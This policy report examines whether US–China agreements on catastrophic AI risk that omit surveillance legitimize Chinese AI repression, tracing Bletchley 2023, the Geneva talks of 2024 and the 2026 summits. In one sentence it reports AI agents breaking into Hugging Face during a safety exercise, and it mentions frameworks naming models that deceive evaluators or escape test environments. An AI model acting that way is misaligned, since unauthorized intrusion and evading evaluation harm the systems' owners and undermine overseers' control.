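# The Legitimation Objection to AI Agreements with China That Are Silent on Surveillance

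## What the objection says and how democracies approve agreements

The legitimation objection holds that if an agreement between China and democratic states on the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) omits surveillance, it makes China's use of AI for repression more acceptable. The objection became a practical matter in 2026, when the United States and China began to negotiate over AI risks and human-rights advocates urged Washington not to overlook Chinese censorship and policing.

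In this report, an agreement on AI risk is "silent" if its text neither limits nor condemns state surveillance. The weight the objection deserves depends largely on whether, in fact, such silence has legitimized or protected repression and whether the objection has affected approval by a democratic legislature.

### AI in Chinese surveillance, policing and censorship

The worst abuses are in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China that is home to most of the country's roughly 12 million Uyghurs, a Turkic and mainly Muslim people. In August 2016 the Chinese Communist Party put Chen Quanguo, previously its secretary in Tibet, in charge of the region, and the authorities went on to detain an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch reported that some camps appear to have closed, but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic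 Muslims remain in prison and that mass surveillance continues. Its statement does not single out AI. The UN Human Rights Office concluded in 2022 that the abuses may constitute crimes against humanity, a finding that Beijing dismissed.

Police use AI through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which has operated since at least August 2016. *China's Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues published by the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, draws on earlier investigations to describe the system. Cameras, some with facial recognition, cover shops, schools and the homes of religious figures. "Wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and checkpoints record licence plates and identity cards. Officials visit Uyghur homes, sometimes daily, and ask about family, neighbours and beliefs. The software combines all this with health,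 banking and vehicle records, flags some people as untrustworthy, and prompts police to check, question or detain them. Heavy electricity use, a large store of food or a habit of avoiding the front door can be enough to get someone flagged.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, covers newer systems. It draws on tests of Chinese models and on procurement notices, company filings and job advertisements, and describes AI at each stage of a criminal case. In Shanghai, the "206 System", developed by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, pools data from police, prosecutors and courts and rates how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that its recommendations on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history,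 and that prosecutors gave defendants the result without the data or the model behind it. If prosecutors using a newer Shanghai model decide against a charge it recommends, they must explain why and file a form for approval. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll-call that flags inmates who seem angry.

The same study's findings directly concern Uyghurs and Tibetans. Commercial developers have little reason to build language models for small languages, so the state pays for them. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated goals is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to track topics and sentiment in those languages, both inside China and in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

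Ryan and colleagues tested for censorship themselves by giving models 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989, along with harmless control images, and asking for a short description of each. Chinese models refused or left out key details more often than American ones did. Some refused even when the researchers reached them through servers in the United States, which suggests that the developers built the censorship into the models. OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers, so the difference was one of degree.

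Procurement notices and company brochures show what officials wanted to buy and what vendors promised, but they are weaker evidence of how well the tools work. Ryan and colleagues concede that generative AI is still at an early stage in the "city brains" that coordinate urban surveillance, and they judge that AI has made the dangers of Chinese criminal justice greater but not different in kind. The Human Rights Foundation, which presses a version of the objection, paid for the study. These limits do not cast doubt on the basic fact that the Chinese state uses AI for repression, says openly that some of the tools serve "stability", and is paying for more of them.

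### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The ASPI paper also argues that Beijing's idea of AI safety puts the security of the regime first. Its main evidence is a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which sorts "safety" risks into 31 categories. The largest group covers content that violates "core socialist values", the party's official list of virtues. A company must test its model on at least 2,000 questions spanning all 31 categories. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. A companion set of test prompts treats asking how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values, so by these terms a chatbot that helped a citizen organize a lawful protest would be unsafe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that check whether a model recognizes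 human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

But Chinese policy also addresses the dangers of advanced AI. TC260, the committee that drafted this standard, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*) that the framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, collects similar statements by Chinese officials. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse".

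So the two governments do share some fears, and a text about those fears need not be a sham. But the framework is guidance, as Zhao explains, while the Interim Measures that China adopted for generative AI services in 2023 are binding and require services to uphold core socialist values. China therefore enforces safety in the political sense by law, while its provisions on catastrophic risk are so far mostly advisory.

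### What a catastrophic-risk agreement would cover

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, AI-assisted biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The dialogue Washington and Beijing plan to open in November 2026 suggests what an agreement might contain. The US calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The two governments also plan to set up a channel for AI incidents.

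Surveillance does not fit well in that list. Police in Xinjiang were using the IJOP in 2016, years before today's most capable models existed, so a limit on building more powerful systems would not stop it. Bessent's examples are dangers that both governments fear from someone or something else, such as a runaway system or a terrorist group. One of the signatories, however, deliberately surveils people within its own borders and regards this as legitimate. A negotiator could omit surveillance in good faith by covering only the dangers that both sides want to avoid.

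### The argument and where it is open to dispute

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. The Chinese state uses AI to watch, censor and police its population, and in Xinjiang this forms part of grave abuses.
2. An agreement on catastrophic AI risk has effects beyond its text. It can change how others see China, what people mean by "AI safety", what else the signatories do about China, and what the Chinese state knows and can do.
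3. When the text is silent on surveillance, at least one of those effects helps the Chinese state to repress.
4. Either this help outweighs what the agreement does to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or the democratic signatories could prevent it at an acceptable cost.
5. Democratic governments ought not to help repression when they could prevent the help at an acceptable cost, or when it outweighs the good that the agreement does.

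The conclusion is that democratic governments should not sign an agreement that is silent on surveillance, or at least should not do so without taking further action on the issue.

Hardly anyone outside the Chinese government disputes that the state uses AI in this way, and few would reject the moral principle at the end of the argument. The steps in between are disputed. Whether silence helps the state depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the police in Xinjiang would do exactly what they do now either way, silence has not helped them in any way that matters, even if signing the agreement is distasteful. Weighing repression against catastrophe is harder still, because the repression is documented, while experts differ widely on the probability of catastrophe.

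### Four claims about how silence helps repression

The word "legitimize" covers several mechanisms, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

The recognition claim is that signing gives Beijing standing as a responsible AI power. Beijing seeks that standing. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all", Yeni Şafak reported. Ryan and colleagues trace a longer campaign, from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 to Xi Jinping's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. But wanting that standing is poor evidence that an agreement confers it. Better evidence would be other governments citing the agreement when they decline to criticize China or when they buy its surveillance systems. The claim would look weak if criticism and votes at the United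 Nations continued as before. A researcher would also have to account for the support Beijing already receives. Human Rights Watch notes that Pakistan, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates have helped Beijing to avoid scrutiny at the UN, which they did without an AI agreement.

The definition claim is that a silent text spreads a meaning of "AI safety" that leaves out abuse by the state. *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, an Open Forum article by three of the ASPI authors, says the meaning current in Silicon Valley already has this gap. In China, one group of companies works with both meanings. The China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 also had input into the new generative AI standards. The claim would gain support if standards bodies or later negotiators copied the silent definition,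 or if governments cited it to keep state abuse out of other documents. It would lose support if rights-based meanings, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, survived intact alongside the agreement. Ryan and colleagues report that the second Trump administration had already dropped civil-rights protections from its own idea of AI safety by 2025, so if rights disappear from American usage, a text agreed with China may have had little to do with it.

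The displacement claim holds that governments drop human-rights pressure, sanctions or laws to protect the agreement. It is the easiest of the four to test because laws and sanctions have dates. In 2021 the United States enacted a ban on goods linked to forced labour in Xinjiang and, together with the EU, the UK and Canada, sanctioned Chinese officials. Human Rights Watch says that the strong international response of earlier years "has fizzled", and the UN Human Rights Office has given no substantive public update since its 2022 report. Most of this decline came before Washington and Beijing had an AI dialogue to protect, so the dialogue cannot have caused it. Britain's case calls for similar caution. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued for British–Chinese work on AI safety, it already expected that even a deep rethink of relations with Beijing would leave human rights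 alone. Supporting the displacement claim would require records of officials citing the agreement as their reason for holding back a sanction or bill, or at least a drop in such measures after signing that trade and other disputes do not explain. The claim would be weaker if governments kept legislating against forced labour while they negotiated on AI.

The last claim, about assistance, is that cooperation gives the Chinese state tools, knowledge or security that help it repress people. The closest precedents are commercial. Cota and colleagues report that Chinese companies and agencies have rented computing power from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to train and run surveillance models, and that Chinese firms used foreign cloud services to access chips the United States had barred from export to China. American export rules do not treat renting out computing power as an export.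 Foreign resources have therefore contributed to repression, but through sales unrelated to safety.

A closer case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. American laboratories developed it to make models helpful and safe. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese engineers have adapted it to train models for political caution. This is a fair example of a safety technique that serves censorship, but the method was in the open literature, so Chinese firms needed no agreement to get it. A police or censorship system that uses something the Chinese side obtained through cooperation would prove the assistance claim. The likelihood of that depends on what the agreement contains. An incident hotline gives the Ministry of Public Security almost nothing, while joint work on how to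 monitor and steer models might give it a lot.

### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the objection opposes any agreement without limits on surveillance. This is linkage, which makes agreement on one subject conditional on concessions on another. The weak form accepts an agreement on catastrophic risk but asks that repression not be forgotten. Two of the clearest statements so far take the weak form. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) calls some cooperation with Beijing necessary but warns against mistaking the state's priorities for those of the Chinese people. The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) asks that repression not be ignored for the sake of guardrails.

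The strong form of the objection needs much more proof than the weak form. The weak form is compatible with a silent text as long as governments pursue human rights on a parallel track of separate laws, sanctions or talks. If silence does some harm, that is reason enough to take these steps, since most of them would do little to hinder the agreement. A defender of the strong form must show that silence does harm that no parallel track could repair, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. The strong form is also less moderate than it sounds. Beijing treats its policing of Xinjiang as a matter of social stability and dismisses all calls to end it, so demanding surveillance limits would probably amount in practice to demanding no agreement at all.

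The four claims also divide between the forms. Governments can answer the definition claim by adding a sentence that limits the agreed terms to the agreement's purposes, the displacement claim by what they do afterwards, and the assistance claim by restricting what they share. Recognition is the hardest to undo because signing the agreement itself confers it.

### Who votes on an agreement

Whether objectors can stop or change an agreement that is silent on surveillance depends on whether a legislature votes on it. In most democracies, the legislature must approve ratification, which is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. But governments often choose forms of agreement that do not need legislative approval.

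In the United States, the word "treaty" covers only agreements that two-thirds of the senators voting must approve before the president may ratify them, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Senators can also approve a treaty with conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) distinguishes reservations, which change American obligations and require the other party's acceptance, from understandings, which interpret the text, and declarations, which state the Senate's position on issues that the treaty raises. Senators could therefore act on the weak form of the objection by consenting to a silent treaty and attaching a declaration on surveillance, without renegotiating the text with Beijing.

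Most U.S. international agreements are now executive agreements rather than treaties. The State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. An executive agreement binds the country without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The most common kind, the congressional-executive agreement, rests on an ordinary law, which needs simple majorities in both houses. Congress usually passes that law in advance, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains, so members may have cast the relevant vote years before anyone drafted the agreement. A president can also conclude a sole executive agreement under the president's own constitutional powers, with no vote in Congress. The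 preference of Congress is only one of eight factors the State Department weighs when it chooses between a treaty and an executive agreement.

Political declarations and other non-binding instruments rank below these. Presidents claim the authority to make them without Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Most joint statements the United States and China might make about AI in the near term would probably take this form. Congress can still secure a role for itself by legislating first. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, for example, required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for congressional review.

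Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the Union approves international agreements. The Council, where the member governments sit, concludes them, but several kinds first need the European Parliament's consent. These include association agreements and agreements in fields where the Parliament shares the power to legislate, such as trade. The Parliament can refuse consent by a majority of the votes cast, but it cannot rewrite the text. Agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy do not need its consent, so a pure security pact on AI might be exempt.

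In Britain the government ratifies treaties, but Parliament can delay ratification. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days. If the Lords vote against ratification, the government can override them by stating its reasons. If the Commons vote against it, a statement starts another 21 days, in which they can vote against it again. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure notes that repeated votes could delay ratification indefinitely. The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* reports that the Commons have never used this power. One reason, according to a Lords debate of March 2026 recorded in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, is that governments tend to refuse the Commons time to debate treaties, which one speaker said makes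 the power "more theoretical than real". The Act does not cover memoranda of understanding, so a British minister could sign an AI agreement that is silent on surveillance as a memorandum, without a vote in either House.

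## China at the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Geneva talks of 2024

The objection first came up in a negotiation over AI in Britain. In the autumn of 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that he had invited China. The arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act had already strained relations with Beijing, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

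### The dispute over the invitation

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing has sanctioned, already opposed inviting China to the summit when he spoke to Channel 4 News (2023) on 11 September. He said that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", as quoted in HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. He was worried more about how Britain would look than about any standing Beijing might gain.

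Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, came closer to the legitimation objection. In a letter sent a week before the summit, she asked him to withdraw China's invitation. Her main reason was that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions" (Forrest and Devlin 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. She also noted that Britain had removed the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks over similar concerns, and wrote that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

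Only part of this criticism is about repression. Distrust of Beijing's promises would be an equally strong reason to oppose a declaration that condemned surveillance, since China could ignore that too. Truss wrote before the text was public, so she was objecting to China's presence and could not have been objecting to anything the text left out. In the remarks the press reported, neither she nor Duncan Smith asked for a clause on surveillance as a condition of China's attendance.

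Few others made the case. Both opponents whom Forrest and Devlin quote are Conservative politicians. Neither the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators who want a firmer line on Beijing, nor Uyghur and human-rights groups seem to have drawn notice at the time for any statement on the invitation, though some may have objected less publicly.

Not everyone who feared Chinese surveillance opposed the invitation. Bob Seely, a Conservative on the Commons foreign affairs committee who had pressed for a tougher China policy, told The Independent that bad rulers might use AI to analyse dissent before it happened. He still called the invitation "broadly good news", because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun. He expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over countries in between, such as India. Darren Jones, the Labour chair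 of the business and trade committee, had argued in UKTN (2023), a technology news site, that China "ought to be" at the summit.

The government's main reply was that it needed to engage China. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. City AM's *UK minister* reports that Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said the summit would deal with safety and not with technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies. Berry's reply answers the assistance claim reasonably well, but neither man answered what Truss had said about repression. Sunak's argument in effect accepts whatever standing China gained as a drawback of engaging it.

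Ministers let Chinese officials attend only the first day of the summit and kept the second for like-minded countries. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said afterwards that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had doubted that it would agree to anything were wrong. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that Sunak had "ridden out the controversy" (Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*).

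### The wording of the declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, contains the phrase "human rights" three times and the word "privacy" once, but does not contain the word "surveillance".

The declaration's references to rights all come in the opening paragraphs, which deal with AI in general, including its use in housing, justice and health. There the governments welcomed work on these issues in existing forums and agreed that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed". They then turned to the most capable models and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The agenda for joint work that follows has two items,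 a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them, and does not mention rights. The declaration therefore counts as a silent agreement, even though it mentions human rights.

One clause could trouble a critic more than the omission. In it, the governments recognized that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which might be convenient for a state that defends its surveillance as lawful and suited to local conditions. But the clause is about policies on frontier AI, and it suited other governments too. Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate, while China already had binding rules for generative AI. Either would have found it hard to accept a text that required them to take the same approach.

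The declaration created no binding duties and needed no ratification. The government informed the Commons a week after the summit ended, in a written statement on 9 November titled *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). Opponents had no vote in which to press for different wording, so they could realistically contest only the guest list, which Sunak refused to change.

### What China did with its seat

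China used the summit to promote its own programme. At the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, China Daily reported. Xi Jinping had announced the initiative weeks before, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that the initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", apparently a reference to American limits on chip exports.

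Chinese official media then made use of the praise. Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) repeated a European news site's judgement that the summit was widely seen as a diplomatic success because it brought senior Chinese and American officials together. The recognition claim predicts this sort of benefit, and Beijing plainly valued it.

It is less clear that the benefit aided repression. Xi had launched his initiative without relying on the summit, before an audience of governments already friendly to Beijing. The host treated China as a partner on the first day but not the second. Critics of the invitation have not pointed to a government that afterwards cited the declaration to excuse Chinese surveillance or to justify buying Chinese surveillance technology. Any damage to Beijing's critics looks small.

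Sunak's side can point to a modest gain. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of China's new AI safety institute counts the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley among the steps that led to it. The study also traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, so the summit probably encouraged an interest that already existed.

### American criticism after the Biden–Xi meeting

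Two weeks after Bletchley, on 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that their experts would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Critics in Washington responded quickly, but hardly any mentioned repression.

The complaints reported by The Washington Times (2023) were mainly about trust and security. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation said the Chinese government was lying and urged Biden to warn Xi against using AI to interfere in the 2024 elections. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wanted a law to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons whatever the two leaders agreed, because nothing Xi told Biden would bind later presidents. Alex Friedland of Georgetown University came closest to raising repression. He described the political content rules in a draft Chinese standard for generative AI but did not offer them as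 a reason to refuse talks.

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made a fuller case in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). The article is mainly concerned with competition, and most of it is about Beijing's bad faith. They recall that entities tied to the Chinese government stole designs from the American nuclear company Westinghouse while it was working with China, and they accuse Beijing of breaking United Nations sanctions on North Korea. They expected Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for easier access to American technology. Repression comes up near the end, where they make the definition claim in a single clause, predicting that Beijing will shape AI norms in ways that "permit its human rights abuses".

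Critics who distrust Beijing can be won over by good verification, or by a dialogue that commits nobody to anything. Neither would satisfy critics who object to the camps and surveillance in Xinjiang. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the Trump–Xi summit of 2026, favours dialogue but opposes signing an agreement, because compliance would be too hard to check. In 2023 and early 2024, American critics mostly asked whether China would cheat, so they put little pressure on the Biden administration to add surveillance to the agenda.

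### The Geneva talks and their two accounts

The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, with other officials from the White House and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. His delegation included the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the Chinese internet. Neither government listed the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as a participant.

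*Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that American officials expected no joint statement and ruled out technical collaboration, and that controls on technology exports were "not up for negotiation". The assistance claim therefore has little basis here, since the Americans were offering no tools or research that a Chinese agency could turn to other uses.

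Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange and said the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, does not mention the misuse. It presents China's approach as "people-centred", calls for the United Nations to lead on global governance, and records a protest at American restrictions on Chinese AI. The State Council's English summary, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), calls those measures "restrictions and repression on China", and neither government's account uses the word "repression" for anything else.

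The Geneva talks show how a government can raise China's conduct without linkage. The Americans did not make the meeting depend on any change in Chinese policing. They criticized China's conduct in the room and then told the public they had done so, and there was no joint text from which Beijing could strike the criticism. This also left Beijing free to do the same with its own grievance.

The Geneva meeting is a weak example of raising surveillance, though. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, observed that the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. The two reporters themselves described China's surveillance system, one of the most intrusive in the world. Briefings before the meeting suggest that the concern was national security. An American official said that China was deploying AI in ways that undermined "both U.S. and allied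 national security", according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). Chhabra and Center may have mentioned Xinjiang, but a Uyghur reader could not learn this from the public account. A government that wanted to use this method on behalf of Uyghurs would have to name them.

Both sides also hoped to gain standing from the meeting. Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that one of China's motives was to show itself as "a responsible power". An American official said that Washington would be more credible with much of the world if it seemed to engage seriously with Beijing. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in China Daily, presented the talks as a platform for the two countries to contribute to global AI rules. Talks of this kind do confer standing, as the recognition claim holds, but Beijing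 was not the only party to gain it, and the American criticism gave other governments a reason to qualify it.

### What followed Geneva

Washington's public criticism of Beijing over the misuse of AI did not stop Beijing from cooperating half a year later. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that in September 2024 China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI in Seoul, which held that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later, MIRI records, Xi publicly agreed with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which was much the same assurance that Beijing had refused to give in Seoul.

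The expert talks lapsed, and the two governments held no formal AI dialogue in the following two years, according to Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. They agreed to start again in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the stall to the make-up of the delegations and recommend that each side pair senior officials with technical experts. None of these accounts gives the American remark about misuse as a cause, though a single meeting is weak evidence that such remarks are harmless.

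### Whether the narrow meaning of safety spread

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution that China co-sponsored. It was the first major international text on AI after Bletchley. The draft resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), includes respect for human rights and privacy in the meaning of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It also asks states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. This counts against the definition claim, which implies that international texts after Bletchley should have kept rights apart from safety.

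Beijing gave up little by signing on to that sentence. The resolution is not binding, and China denies that its policing in Xinjiang violates anyone's rights. Strong language may even have served Beijing better than silence, since China could appear as a sponsor of human rights in AI while the IJOP continued to flag Uyghurs to the police. This is a problem for the view that a sentence on rights would remove an agreement's legitimating effect.

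The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the successor to Bletchley, gives the definition claim somewhat more support. Ten countries and the EU, without China, signed a leaders' declaration that commits them to "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The Bletchley text does not mention democratic values, so the democracies may well have given up that language to include more countries. But China was not necessarily the reason. Ministers from a larger group, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, issued a separate statement the next day that also leaves out democratic values. China joined those talks but did not sign, The Independent reported. Neither Seoul text mentions surveillance, and the governments that signed the leaders' declaration left it out even though they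 did not need China's signature.

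## The US–China AI talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Officials made an announcement about AI after each meeting, but none was a treaty. Testing the objection on these talks means relying on fact sheets, press briefings and a television interview, which give little detail but show what each government chose to put in writing.

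### Beijing in May

After the first summit, the American news about AI came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that the two sides had discussed "guardrails" and that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to an AFP report in Space War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* noted that he also spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

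The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued on 17 May, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI, human rights or surveillance. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries' leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He described the countries as "two leading AI powers".

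Beijing evidently cared more than Washington about making the agreement known, as we would expect if the recognition claim is right. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same pattern across the whole summit, with the Americans advertising deals afterwards and the Chinese advertising "a doctrine". Even so, the warmest recognition China received on AI in May was Bessent's word "superpowers", which described China's strength and not how responsibly it uses the technology. He could have said it without any agreement.

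### Washington in September

Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning a dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for it because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They cited the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. Those partnerships, which China formed when the United States had agreed only to talk, are a good example of the standing that the recognition claim is about.

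Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control". Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the American wording, as quoted and summarized in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

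| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel; "incident" left undefined | A bilateral channel; "incident" left undefined |
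| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two versions are nearly identical, with a mild disagreement over the name. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that the Chinese ministry separately said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence" but kept writing "AI".

The September agreement is silent on surveillance. Neither government named any risks in these passages. The Chinese list has eight items, including Iran and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, and none concerns human rights. It mentions the police only in an item on joint drug investigations.

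It is harder to say that it spreads a narrow meaning of AI safety, as the definition claim predicts, because it doesn't define the term. Xi said during the visit that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. After the 2024 Geneva talks, the White House had criticized China for "misuse" of AI. Both governments can now use the word comfortably, but this does nothing for Uyghurs under surveillance.

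The incident channel has a more definite purpose. In July, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and before the summit American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted several American specialists on what the two sides might report to each other. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

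Police surveillance inside China fits none of these descriptions. Repression abroad is the only kind the channel might cover. If Chinese agents used AI to break into the accounts of Uyghur exiles in the United States, that would closely resemble Sisson's second category. Neither government has defined an incident, so American officials could at least propose that such cases count.

Negotiators who sought a clause on domestic surveillance would probably not get far. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If a hotline is near that limit, a clause on domestic surveillance would go well past it.

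### What "respect" means in the September formula

The word "respect", which appears outside the AI passages, may matter more to the recognition claim than anything inside them. In May the White House described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American formula had become "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told reporters in Washington that this included respect for each country's "choice of social system and development path", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement that Chinese state media paid the Los Angeles Times to carry.

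Guo then described the AI dialogue as resting on the same three principles, Yeni Şafak reported. An American official who raised facial recognition in Xinjiang at the dialogue could therefore expect Beijing to reply that he was breaching a principle his own president had accepted. That is Wang Yi's reading, and Washington can reject it. But the acceptance that advocates fear comes from the general formula for the relationship. That formula would be the same if the two leaders had never discussed AI, and adding a sentence on surveillance to the AI text would not change it.

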